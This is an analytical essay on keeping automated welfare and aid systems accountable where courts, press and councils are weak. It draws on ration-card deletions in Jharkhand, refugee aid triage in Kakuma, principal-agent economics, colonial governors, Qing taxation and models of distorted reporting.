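# Governing through automated systems where human institutions are absent

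## The problem and its terms

Governments, companies and aid agencies have long run places they could not observe well. They now rely more on software to do so, including databases used to decide who gets food, phone surveys that replace inspections, and AI tools that predict where hunger will spread. Working courts, newspapers and elected councils catch some of the mistakes such systems make, but in many places these institutions are missing or too weak to do so. Little research directly addresses what keeps an automated system serving legitimate aims in those places. Much of the evidence comes by analogy from older forms of distant rule, such as empires, planned economies and development programmes.

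In 2017 officials in the Indian state of Jharkhand were deleting ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number. One belonged to a family in the village of Karimati. Activists raised the cancelled cards at a public hearing on 21 August, and on 1 September a written complaint went to the district supply officer with a copy of the mother's Aadhaar card. Her daughter Santoshi Kumari, aged 11, died on 28 September after about eight days with hardly any food, according to campaigners' findings in Scroll.in's *Denied food because she did not have Aadhaar-linked ration card*. The family had offices to complain to, but the new card came two weeks after her death. In Newslaundry's *Jharkhand minister admits Simdega girl's death 'a big failure of the government'* (2017), the state's food minister cited a district inquiry that attributed the death to illness, but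 he confirmed the deletion and the refusal of rations.

The automation here was crude. Officials gave the order, and a shopkeeper turned people away because two records were not linked. Political scientists describe such relationships in terms of principals and agents. A principal is the person or body on whose behalf someone or something acts, such as a government or a company's headquarters. An agent is whoever or whatever does the acting, such as a governor, a contractor or an AI system. Agents may have interests of their own, and Stephenson and Gersen (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, find that this causes problems in virtually every relationship within government, including that between any supervisor and subordinate.

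A periphery is a place governed from elsewhere, where the principal sees little of what happens and residents have little influence over the principal. Distance alone does not make a place a periphery. A rich, remote island with an outspoken newspaper and a seat in parliament hardly counts as one, but a slum within sight of the ministry may.

### Governing as a loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper argues that a system has to act on its surroundings to reach a goal, that it needs some way of choosing useful actions, and that it needs measurements to choose them. These requirements form a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which each round of sensing picks up what the last intervention changed.

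The running example is a thermostat, in which the sensor that calls for heat also registers whether the heat came. Distant rule lacks this built-in feedback, because a family knows that its ration has stopped but the ministry that could change the rule does not. It therefore helps to distinguish two further steps, reporting and correcting.

| Step | In a ration programme | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
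| Sensing | Finding out who lives where and who is hungry | Inspectors, census-takers, village officials |
| Deciding | Setting a rule and applying it to each household | Ministers, and officials with some discretion |
| Acting | Handing over the food or refusing it | Local officials, contractors, shopkeepers |
| Reporting | Getting news of the results back to the centre | Auditors, the press, elected representatives |
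| Correcting | Restoring a ration, changing the rule, punishing abuse | Courts, legislatures, and residents who leave or revolt |

Sensing and deciding both go wrong when a model meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, a difference called distribution shift. For example, a model fitted to the spending of city households may misjudge herders who keep their wealth in goats. One possible result is an exclusion error, which wrongly denies a benefit to someone entitled to it. The opposite mistake, an inclusion error, gives aid to someone who could do without it. The two errors may not be equally harmful. *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid* (allAfrica) argues that in Kakuma, a camp of about 300,000 refugees in northern Kenya, inclusion errors waste little because nearly everyone is poor and better-off families share with their neighbours, whereas an exclusion error can kill.

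At the acting step, a person can sometimes correct for a bad reading. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) checks fingerprints in Kenya's camps before it hands out food, and its procedure lets staff use a photograph or a short interview instead when the prints do not match. This does not always work, and a mechanic told Forced Migration Review that he had missed a month's money because the scanner had not detected his prints. People on the spot can also do harm through local capture, the diversion of a programme or institution to serve powerful local people, as when a headman fills the beneficiary list with his relatives.

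Information distortion is the loss or falsification of facts as reports pass from the periphery to the centre, and it can happen without anyone lying. Three weeks before Santoshi Kumari's death, Jharkhand's food secretary announced that every ration card in the state was now linked to Aadhaar and that 1.16 million people had been removed from the lists as holders of fake or duplicate cards. Deleting an unlinked card raises the linked share of those that remain, so the figure improved whether the deleted card was fraudulent or belonged to a hungry household. Campaigners quoted by Scroll.in also disputed the figure, because the government's online records showed links for only about 17 million of the 23 million people covered.

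A centre that distrusts its reports can check them in two broad ways, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named in a 1984 paper. "Police-patrol" oversight is routine monitoring. "Fire-alarm" oversight relies on third parties to complain when something goes wrong. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz* summarises the paper as arguing that the US Congress prefers fire-alarm oversight. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds a reason: patrols take time and effort and win few votes. Both methods raise the detection probability, the chance that an agent's misconduct is discovered and punished. But fire-alarm oversight needs someone to complain and someone to hear the complaint, so it is likely to fail first in a periphery.

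With those people in place, even large automated systems can be checked. In South Africa, a think tank and a civil society movement challenged the automated vetting behind a social grant. The High Court found the vetting unconstitutional, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026), and the government has appealed. In the Indian state of Telangana, reporters traced several thousand wrongful exclusions to faulty data, according to the Pulitzer Center. The News Minute's *Should be cautious* reports that the Supreme Court ordered field checks of about 1.9 million cancelled ration cards.

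Residents themselves are the last resort, and objecting can be dangerous for them. In 2025 WFP and the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, used data from a social registry (described in WFP 2025) to sort Kakuma's households into four categories. They cut off assistance to two of the categories, about a third of the camp. *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* (Yahya 2025) reports that people protested and burned down a food distribution centre, and that about 6,000 left. Police killed at least two people. WFP later gave one of the excluded categories a $4 cash transfer, though not necessarily because of the protests.

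The new system also had a formal appeals process, the Joint Recourse Mechanism, which WFP (2025) says moved some households into higher-need categories. But Yahya, a refugee and researcher who lives in the camp and lost out under the new system, found no structured, accessible or timely way to contest a classification. Both accounts may be right, since an appeals process can help some people while others are unable to reach it.

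To close, the loop needs corrective feedback, meaning information about harm or error that reaches someone able and motivated to put it right. Each part of that definition can fail separately. Jharkhand's food minister wrote to his own department in April to ask on what basis officials were cancelling cards, and by October, Newslaundry reported, he had neither an answer nor a count of the deletions. The district office had a written complaint, but local officers said the online portal for issuing a new card was down. In a case with no automation, US officials and aid workers warned advisers to President Trump that cuts to food aid would cause deaths in Kakuma. The advisers had the power to act, but Murphy, Barry-Jester and Otieno (2025), in *After Trump Officials Cut Food Aid to Kenya, Children Starved to Death*, found that the warnings changed nothing in time.

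The speed of correction matters too. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however good its heater. Somebody in Karimati did correct the error, but only after a delay.

### Fidelity and legitimacy

Fidelity is how closely an agent carries out what its principal wants, whether or not those wants are legitimate. Much of the writing on principals and agents is about how to increase fidelity, but more is not always better. Loyal officials made Nazi Germany more dangerous, for example. Risse and Stollenwerk (2018) point out in *Limited Statehood Does Not Equal Civil War* that it was a consolidated state with a monopoly over the means of violence, and that it gave no security to Jews, homosexuals and others among its population.

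Philosophers draw a similar line between effective authority, which people obey, and legitimate authority, which has the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also separates two uses of the word "legitimate". In the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive sense, a regime is legitimate if its people believe in it. In the normative sense, it must meet some standard of justification. The normative sense is the useful one here, because people who are frightened or badly informed may go along with almost anything.

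Legitimate aims, then, are purposes that respect the basic rights of those governed and are set through recognised procedures by people entitled to set them. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge legitimacy by procedure alone or to look at the substance of what a government does. This definition requires both, much as John Locke held that consent cannot make an authority legitimate if it suspends natural law. An aim can still meet the definition without being just. John Rawls thought that institutions could be both legitimate and unjust, and a lawful government that reduces rations unwisely may be an example.

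The phrase "people entitled to set them" is a problem because refugees in Kakuma did not choose WFP's donors, and people under occupation did not elect the occupier's parliament. A principal can answer carefully to voters at home without answering to anyone in the periphery.

We can ask of any such system whether it does what the centre wants, and whether anyone holds the centre itself to account. For the second question, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows a test from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost adds a separate condition, non-domination, which requires that the people affected keep a practical ability to challenge and override decisions. A published audit could satisfy much of Bovens's test and still leave a refused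 household with no practical way to challenge or override the refusal.

Progress on one question can make the other worse. Better sensors and more obedient agents raise fidelity for whoever owns them. Under an illegitimate centre, people's only protection may be a clerk who loses a file or a soldier who pretends not to see someone. Replacing that clerk or soldier with a perfectly faithful agent removes the protection.

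### Three kinds of absence

In some places the institutions never existed. *Areas of Limited Statehood and Governance* (Börzel and Risse, 2021) describes places where the state is too weak to enforce central decisions or uphold a monopoly on force. These places are not necessarily lawless, because local leaders, companies and international agencies often make rules and provide services there. But a household wronged through a database run from far away may find that no local body has authority over whoever runs it. Limited statehood refers to a state's present capacity, so the term also includes places where institutions used to work.

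Elsewhere, war or state failure destroyed these institutions. Somalia has had 35 years of conflict, and WFP cannot reach all of the 6 million people there who face hunger. Its partners collect data, and AI tools help the agency position supplies before conditions get worse, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). In Yemen, WFP has monitored food security with phone surveys during a war in which the parties show little transparency or accountability, as PRIO's *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* describes. In both countries technology has rebuilt part of the sensing step, but that alone does not help a family with a complaint.

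The collapse of formal institutions rarely leaves people with no institutions at all. *The Illusion of Governance* (Forus, 2026) reports that displaced people in eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo who have problems with registration or identity checks seldom get help from formal oversight bodies, and often turn to local groups that give legal guidance and document grievances. Forus has an interest in this account because its members are civil society organisations.

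In other places, someone keeps the institutions out through secrecy, occupation or the fence of a camp, though courts and newspapers may be working a few miles away. *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (The Diplomat, 2025) describes refugee families in Bangladesh who lost their rations in a dispute over biometric enrolment. They held a sit-in outside the camp office, sent registered letters to two government officials and UNHCR, and finally complained to four UN special rapporteurs. None of the people or bodies they appealed to was a court, and special rapporteurs, who are independent experts, cannot order anyone to restore a ration.

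The reason an institution is absent affects what could take its place. A district that never had a court might welcome one, and a collapsed state may still have former judges and journalists. An authority that has deliberately shut such people out will probably resist any substitute, human or technical, for the same reasons it excluded them.

### How uncorrected errors grow

When clerks apply the rules, most uncorrected errors stay small. A clerk who misreads the rules harms the people that clerk serves, and a clerk in the next district may read them correctly. Software applies the same reading to every household that meets its criteria, so its mistakes can affect many households at once and in the same way. If central authorities draw their reports from the same database, they may not notice these mistakes. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control even to AI far below superintelligence,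 and they connect this to work on gradual disempowerment, the incremental loss of human influence over economies and states.

How bad this can get is a historical question. The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, examines state projects that ended in mass death or upheaval, among them Soviet collectivisation, forced resettlement in Tanzania and China's Great Leap Forward, which led to the famine of 1959–61. He argues that a "full-fledged disaster" needs four elements at once:

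- an administrative ordering of society, with the registers, maps and standard categories that make people legible to officials;
- a high-modernist ideology, meaning an uncritical faith in the rational design of social life;
- an authoritarian state willing to use its full coercive power;
- a "prostrate civil society" that cannot resist.

Scott calls the registers unremarkable tools, as necessary to public welfare as to a despot, and does not blame them alone. The ideology was not always harmful either, because planners in parliamentary societies had to bargain with organised citizens, and the planners' ambitions could even spur reform. Much the same plan could end in reform or catastrophe, depending largely on whether anyone could resist it. War, revolution and economic collapse often remove the ability to resist, and late colonial rule sometimes did.

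Automated systems make the first element easy to achieve, and a periphery comes close to the fourth by definition. The other two vary widely. An aid agency has no army, and most ration databases will never come close to causing a famine. Scott's book also has limits as evidence. He chose disasters and reasoned back to their causes, so the book does not show how often the same elements came together and did less harm. No machine made the decisions in any of his main cases. The history gives good reason to worry about places where nobody can object, but it does not measure the risk. Whether automation raises or lowers that risk depends on what happens at each step of the loop.

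## Why agents far from the centre drift

Over time, an agent far from the centre may come to serve purposes other than the principal's. Economists trace this drift to the agent both knowing more than the principal and wanting something different. If a village official wanted exactly what the ministry wanted, the official's extra knowledge would only help. A selfish official could be corrected with an order if the ministry could see everything the official saw.

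Distance widens the gap between what agents know and what the centre knows. News costs more to send, and faraway places differ from the capital in their crops, climate and incomes, so the centre has to let its agents adapt policy to local conditions. In *Size and Dynastic Decline*, a study of China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), Sng (2011) points out that this flexibility makes it harder for a ruler to tell corruption from sensible adjustment. If a magistrate sends in half the usual tax, the ruler may not know whether the harvest failed or the magistrate kept the rest.

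### What honesty costs

As one remedy, Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have something to lose if dismissed. Aidt, in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, works out how much more, using the example of a firm that offers a tax collector a bribe to hide its profits.

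Call the collector's wage w, the wage available in another job w₀, the bribe b and the detection probability p. An honest collector earns w. A corrupt one keeps both the wage and the bribe with probability 1 − p. With probability p the collector loses both and falls back on w₀. If the collector cares only about expected income, honesty pays at least as well when

w ≥ (1 − p)(w + b) + p·w₀

Subtracting (1 − p)w and p·w₀ from both sides and dividing by p gives the Becker-Stigler condition:

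w − w₀ ≥ b(1 − p)/p

The left side is the wage premium, and the right side is the bribe multiplied by the odds of getting away with it. For a bribe of 100, the premium grows very quickly as detection becomes less likely:

| Detection probability | Premium needed | Premium needed if there is also a fine of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 800 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | 4,800 |

If the chance of being caught is 2% (p = 0.02), a corrupt collector escapes 49 times for each time he is caught, so to deter him the job has to be worth 49 bribes more than the alternative. A fine reduces this premium only by the amount of the fine. Replacing the premium entirely would take a fine of 4,900, which few officials could pay and a court or other body would have to collect. Partly for this reason, some empires put governors on trial when they came home.

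Becker and Stigler also suggested a cheaper arrangement. Officials post a bond equal to what they could gain from misconduct, draw interest on it as extra salary, and get the money back as a pension after an honest career. Aidt notes that new officials may be unable to borrow enough for the bond. The Royal African Company, founded in 1660 mainly to trade in slaves, had other people pledge the money on an agent's behalf. Hill's unpublished paper on how Britain restrained its colonial governors, *The Agency Problem of Empire*, reports that these pledges often reached ten times the agent's annual salary.

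The company still had trouble controlling its agents, and Hill attributes much of this to disease in West Africa. Mortality was high, and almost no agents renewed their two- or three-year contracts. The formula above covers a single decision, but in practice the threat of dismissal depends on how much future income an agent would lose. Agents who expect a long career can be deterred with a smaller premium each year because they would lose many years of it, but those who expect to die or leave soon have little to lose at any wage the company can afford.

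High pay has other weaknesses. In some of the models Aidt's survey covers, officials who stay corrupt demand bigger bribes to cover the bigger risk. In others, the extra inspectors take bribes too. Fire-alarm oversight is often the cheapest way to raise p, but where it fails, the centre has to pay for patrols or wage premiums.

A centre may reasonably decide that honest officials cost too much. If most potential tax collectors are corruptible and few firms owe tax, a government can end up with more money by paying what economists call capitulation wages, which are so low that only corrupt people take the job. Aidt thinks the very low pay of officials in many developing countries suggests that governments often do this, but he also cites a cross-country study in which higher relative pay was associated with less corruption.

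### Who really decides

Bribery is a simple case because everyone knows in advance that it is wrong. Much of a governor's work, such as deciding where to build a road or how much tax a district can bear, is harder to judge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its model shows how a principal can lose most real authority while keeping all formal authority.

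In the model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. At least one project would be very bad for the principal, and at least one would be very bad for the agent. If the principal has learned what the projects would bring, she picks her favourite. If only the agent has, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because a blind choice might be much worse. If neither has, they do nothing.

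Suppose the principal is informed in 10% of cases and the agent in 90%, independently of each other. The principal then gets her own choice 10% of the time, the agent's proposal goes through 81% of the time, and nothing happens in the other 9%. She could have overruled him in every case. How much she loses depends on how closely their interests match. If the agent's favourite project gives her on average 80% of what her own would, she gets about 75% of the best possible result. If it gives her 10%, she gets about 18%.

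Approving the proposal makes sense only if the agent's preferred option is no worse for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that when some proposals would do damage, she can refuse to approve any until the agent produces evidence that rules out the damaging ones. But she has to be able to verify that evidence, and a distant principal often can't.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority from a principal to her agents, since a principal with too many decisions or too little time investigates fewer of them. If she investigates more, an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to find out what would work. He may also keep what he knows to himself. In the model, a subordinate whose interests are far enough from his superior's does better if the superior stays ignorant. Monitoring for corruption does not have this drawback, because closer checks on a tax collector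 simply make theft less attractive.

Britain's Colonial Office, for example, supervised territories around the world from 1854 through governors. In the colonies that restricted them least, governors held all executive power and could make law by proclamation. The Secretary of State for the Colonies could overrule a governor, though according to a 1938 account of the office no minister would do so lightly, and he relied mainly on that governor for the facts. The minister's strongest remaining power was over governors' careers, because he decided who got which colony.

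### Governors with friends in London

That power helps only if the minister uses it to reward good work. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) tested whether ministers did so, using records of all 456 governors who served in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. The data exclude India, which had a separate ministry. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if the two shared ancestry, both held aristocratic titles, both went to Eton, or both attended Oxford or Cambridge.

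Xu compared each governor with himself, with and without a connection, because men from grand families might differ in ability from other governors. Ministers changed about every three years, for reasons that had little to do with any particular colony, so a governor could gain or lose a connection without doing anything, and about a fifth of them did at some point. The measure of connection is loose, because shared ancestry could mean a link of up to 16 steps on a family tree, but such errors would be more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

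The same governor earned 9.8% more when he was connected to the minister. Salaries were fixed for each post, so the gain came from promotion to larger, better-paid colonies. Xu also compared the same governor's performance in the same colony under different ministers. During the patronage period, annual revenue was about 4% lower in years when the governor was connected to the minister. Most of the fall was in customs receipts, and connected governors were more likely to grant exemptions from import duties. They also spent about 11% less on public works.

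In 1930 the Warren Fisher reform put appointments under an independent board. The pay gain for connected governors fell from 12.7% before the reform to a level indistinguishable from zero afterwards, and the revenue gap disappeared. The published article, *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), reports the same pattern. Xu's summary in Microeconomic Insights, *The costs of public sector patronage*, puts the pay gain at 10% and the revenue loss at 4% for the patronage period. Because the reform came at a single date, early in the Great Depression, it is harder to be sure that it caused the change. But Xu compares connected and unconnected governors in the same years, so a slump that hit all colonies alike would not explain the change.

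In Becker-Stigler terms, a connection may have lowered p by making punishment less likely. A governor with a friend in office may have been no harder to observe than anyone else, but he had less reason to fear for his career. This is an interpretation, because we cannot tell from Xu's data whether connected governors were lazy, corrupt or more willing to give way to local pressure. Connections do not always have this effect. Xu cites research in which Chinese officials with ties to the Central Committee performed better, and suggests that the effect depends on whether connections replace good results as a route to promotion or make good results count for more.

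Revenue also measures fidelity to the Crown, and is a poor measure of whether the people of a colony were better off. The evidence suggests that the lower tax take under connected governors did not help them, since the exemptions went to the settler elite, public investment fell, and newspapers reported more unrest. The damage may also have lasted. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu, 2019) found that countries with more patronage governors in their past have less capacity to raise taxes today.

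### Why Qing China taxed so little

Unlike a minister in London, a Qing emperor did not answer to a parliament and could dismiss or punish any official, yet his state collected little tax by western European standards. Sng attributes this to weak monitoring. Officials far from Beijing could extort money from taxpayers, especially poor ones, with little risk. The emperor had a long-term interest in not taking so much that people rebelled, but his officials, who moved on after a few years, did not. He could not stop the extortion, so he kept the official tax low enough that people could bear the total.

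On this account, economic growth can weaken a state. A richer population can pay more tax, but it also gives the emperor's agents more to extort. If extortion grows faster than the emperor's ability to monitor it, he has to cut the official tax rate further. China's population rose from under 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850. In Sng's reconstruction, Qing revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined while the economy was still growing. Spending on public goods began to shrink in the second half of the century, before the major military troubles that started in 1796.

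The geographic evidence is also consistent with this argument. In 1853, news that rebels had captured Wuchang took eight days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. Sng found that land tax per head was higher near the capital than far from it, and that counties were more densely packed there, even after allowing for other regional differences. The published version, *Size and dynastic decline* (2014), keeps both the argument and the finding that the state taxed and administered least in distant regions.

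Ma and Rubin (2018), in *The Paradox of Power*, argue instead that the emperor chose a weak administration. An emperor with unlimited power could not credibly promise to leave his officials' wealth alone, so a high salary would have been a poor incentive because he could take it back in the next crisis. But if he lacked the means to find hidden income, officials could feel fairly safe keeping it. On their account, he therefore paid officials little, asked for little tax, and let them collect illegal surcharges on top, so that what looks like corruption was part of how the system paid its staff.

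Ma and Rubin support this with a pattern described by the seventeenth-century scholar Huang Zongxi. Reformers repeatedly folded the illegal surcharges into the official tax and promised no more, but new surcharges then appeared on top of the higher rate. Taxpayers had good reason to distrust the promise, because no one could hold the ruler to it.

In both accounts, the ruler keeps taxes low for fear of revolt. Sng's explains more directly why the state's presence weakened with distance from the centre, while Ma and Rubin's better explains why rulers invested so little in administration even in times of peace and prosperity. They disagree most about what cheaper monitoring would do. If Sng is right that information was simply too expensive, a ruler who became able to monitor the provinces would curb extortion and could then safely raise the official tax. If Ma and Rubin are right that weak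 monitoring made officials feel secure, the ruler would first have to convince them that he would not use the information to rob them. The Becker-Stigler condition assumes similar trust, because a wage premium deters misconduct only if the agent believes the principal will keep paying it.

Large empires could sometimes tighten control over their distant territories. In the late eighteenth century, Spain introduced new provincial governors, called intendants, into its American colonies at different times in different places. In *Bourbon Reforms and State Capacity in the Spanish Empire*, Martinez, Chiovelli and colleagues found that the intendants raised Crown revenue considerably and that rebellions by exploited indigenous peoples became less common. The intendants also stirred up anti-Spanish feeling among the colonial-born elite, which may have helped the independence movements.

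### What the telegraph changed

If distance causes drift, faster communication should reduce it. The telegraph allows a test of this, because it cut the time to send a message and get a reply between London and its colonies from months to days. A stable transatlantic line opened in 1866, and cables reached India in 1870 and Australia in 1872. Hill argues that, outside India, the order in which colonies were connected depended mostly on where they lay along the cable route rather than on how badly their governors behaved.

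Hill reasoned that if London paid its governors high salaries to keep them honest, it could have paid them less once the telegraph arrived. London could then recall a dishonest governor within days, so he would lose the salary he would once have earned while letters crossed the ocean. But in pay records from 1864 to 1910, connection to the telegraph was associated with a fall of only about £34 in annual salary, when average salaries on most continents were several thousand pounds. The fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Hill concluded that London did not rely on high pay to control its governors.

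The test is weaker than it looks. If a governor stands to lose a six-year term and the telegraph speeds up his dismissal by three months, the pay premium needed to keep him honest falls by only about 4%. If half of a £3,000 salary were premium, that would be a cut of about £60, which Hill's estimate is too imprecise to rule out. Salaries may also have been slow to change for ordinary bureaucratic reasons. Xu found that the size of a colony explained about three-quarters of the variation in governors' pay. This supports Hill's conclusion, but for a more mundane reason, since it suggests that the Colonial Office attached salaries to posts and did not adjust them for the risk of misconduct.

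Hill also points out that a telegraph shortens the delay between learning of misconduct and acting on it, but does not by itself make anyone more likely to learn of it. The probability of detection, p in the Becker-Stigler condition, therefore does not change. Raising it requires another source of information in the colony, and London's inspectors would themselves have needed monitoring.

Hill thinks London found another source of restraint on its governors in the settlers. Beginning with Nova Scotia in 1848, it gave colonies with large settler populations control over their domestic affairs, so that people who lived with a governor's decisions could also restrain him. Colonies with few Europeans, such as the Gold Coast, got little of this control before independence. But the settlers had their own interests, and governors came to favour cheap loans for them and argued against making them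 pay for their own defence.

In 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, governor of the Cape Colony in what is now South Africa, set out to start a war with the neighbouring Zulu kingdom. The colony had governed its own domestic affairs since 1872. Hill lists several possible motives for Frere, including pressure from colonists who wanted cheap land. Frere and a colleague sent London false reports of a Zulu threat, and the war that followed killed thousands of Zulus and cost Britain £4.9 million before London recalled both men. Hill accepts that better communications alone would not have prevented the war; a faster line would have delivered the same false reports sooner.

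## How reports are distorted on their way to the centre

Frere misled London deliberately, but a centre can be badly informed even when nobody lies to it. The writer Leonard Woolf spent several years before 1914 as a civil administrator in Ceylon and came to feel that the British would never know how their subjects there lived. He still admired the ideal of the lone officer who "knows the country". Bayly (1993) points out in *Knowing the Country* that even such an officer depended on local informants, agents and spies, whom the British did not trust.

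News from a periphery passes through such people and then through every official above them. Each may lose part of it by accident or distort it for his own benefit. Economists have modelled both problems.

### Loss by layers

Oliver Williamson analysed accidental loss in 1967, two years after Gordon Tullock made a similar argument about government departments. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, explain, Williamson assumed that each level of a hierarchy passes on a fixed share of what matters and that nobody further up restores what is missing. The losses therefore multiply. If each level passes on 90%, five levels leave 0.9⁵, or 59%. (Williamson left the top level out of this sum because it has nobody to report to, so his version of a five-level organisation keeps 66%.)

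The length of the chain depends on how many people each supervisor manages. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 village officers and each step up the chain preserves 90% of a report. If every supervisor manages ten people, a report takes four steps to reach the minister, and 66% of it gets through. If every supervisor manages five, it takes six steps and 53% gets through. But a supervisor with a smaller team can listen to each member more carefully, and if this raised the share preserved at each step to about 93%, the smaller teams would do just as well.

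Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments by word of mouth along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some conclusions came out reversed. In another test, eighteen people in turn copied the previous person's drawing, and what began as an owl ended as a recognisable cat. Participants could be satisfied that they had left out only minor details, so even a conscientious official may say his summary is complete when it is not.

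The ruler's limited attention adds to the problem. When an empire gains a province, its ruler can learn about it only by accepting less detail about the old ones. The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom Williamson quoted, thought that the leaders of large authoritarian organisations were especially likely to operate in "purely imaginary worlds".

The 90% is only an illustration, and stories told from memory probably decay faster than written returns. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller also doubted that losses have to accumulate, arguing in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors in check. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true, but a superior who has a second source, or who knows how a subordinate tends to exaggerate, can correct some of the copy's errors.

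Software can copy a record through any number of levels without altering it. Information is then lost between levels only where someone condenses the records into a summary. However, accurate copying does not correct a false original entry, such as a pollution reading that an official has tampered with.

### Vagueness on purpose

An official who reports a disaster may want the centre to respond a little more generously than the centre itself would choose. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such an official can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that reports can be more informative when the official's interests are closer to the centre's.

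*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) uses a standard version of the model that is easy to calculate. Suppose the share of a district's harvest that has failed is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the official sees it. The centre wants to send relief that matches the loss exactly, while the official wants relief that exceeds it by a fixed amount b, his bias. Each side is worse off by the square of the difference between the relief sent and the amount it wants. The official faces no penalty for lying, and the centre cannot check his report.

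The centre cannot trust an exact figure. If it believed every number, the official would add b to the true one. The centre would learn to subtract b, the official would add more, and so on. The official can still report rough categories such as "slight", "serious" and "severe", and the centre responds to each with relief for the middle of its range. An official whose loss falls on a boundary must be indifferent between the two words. Otherwise, officials just to one side of the boundary would use the other word. Indifference at each boundary requires each range to be 4b wider than the one below it.

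With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges fit, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 and cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth does not, because even if the lowest range had no width at all, the others would need 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. In general, N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, so the largest number of distinguishable reports is

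N = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The last column of the table shows how much of the centre's original uncertainty, measured as variance, remains after it hears the report.

| Bias b | Most reports possible | Cuts | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
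| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

An official who wants extra relief is precise about small losses and vague about large ones. At b = 0.05, "severe" covers any loss from 47% of the harvest to all of it. An official who wants to hide damage would do the reverse, with "slight" covering the widest range. In both cases the centre learns most from reports that go against the reporter's interest.

This hurts the official too. On average he would do better if he could commit to telling the truth, because the centre's response would then differ from what he wants by only b. The centre knows that without that commitment he will always be tempted to exaggerate.

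Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem stands. It assumes no audits, no penalties and no boss who remembers last year's report, though real officials often face these. The model fits best where nobody can check an official's claims, as is often the case in a periphery.

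Real hierarchies have both problems at once. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) models a report that passes through a chain of people who may all want to influence the final decision. The intermediaries cannot make the report more informative unless some people in the chain randomise what they say.

Accidental errors can make reports more useful to the centre. In an example from Blume and colleagues with b = 0.1, a random message has a 1 in 126 chance of replacing the official's own. Because the centre allows for this, it responds more generously to the lowest reports, which makes the official more willing to send them. The official can then report in three categories instead of two, and the centre's average loss falls by about 3%. If errors are frequent enough, some information can get through even when b is between 0.25 and 0.5.

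### The office that handled the complaints

Some governments try to get round self-interested officials by inviting citizens to complain. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) traced such complaints through a Chinese bureaucracy using emails leaked in December 2014 from the Communist Party's propaganda department in a place they call J. Prefecture. The department searched the internet for local complaints and reported on them to the province above. But the prefecture's leaders controlled the promotion of the department's head, and some of the complaints were about their own administration.

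The archive held 2,768 emails from 2012 to 2014, including 643 monitoring reports. Some of these reports stayed inside the prefecture. Others went by email to the provincial department, with a subject line asking provincial leaders to inspect them. By comparing the two sets, Pan and Chen could see which complaints the prefectural department had recorded but not sent up. They focused on January to November 2014, when the archive was fullest.

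| Complaints | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

Pan and Chen counted a county as tied if at least two members of the prefecture's top party committee came from it or had worked there. The department could treat similar accusations differently. It told the province about a police chief in one county who had allegedly tortured people into confessing, but withheld a complaint from another county that about ten city officers had beaten members of the public outside a provincial conference on social stability.

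A complaint that accused the prefecture of wrongdoing was still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up after Pan and Chen allowed for several innocent explanations. The department might, for instance, have dropped hearsay or matters the prefecture could settle itself. It also preferred mild complaints to angry ones, and complaints about a single household to those affecting many people, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to select the most important complaints. The evidence of protection for tied counties is weaker, reaching significance only at the 10% level in the full analysis.

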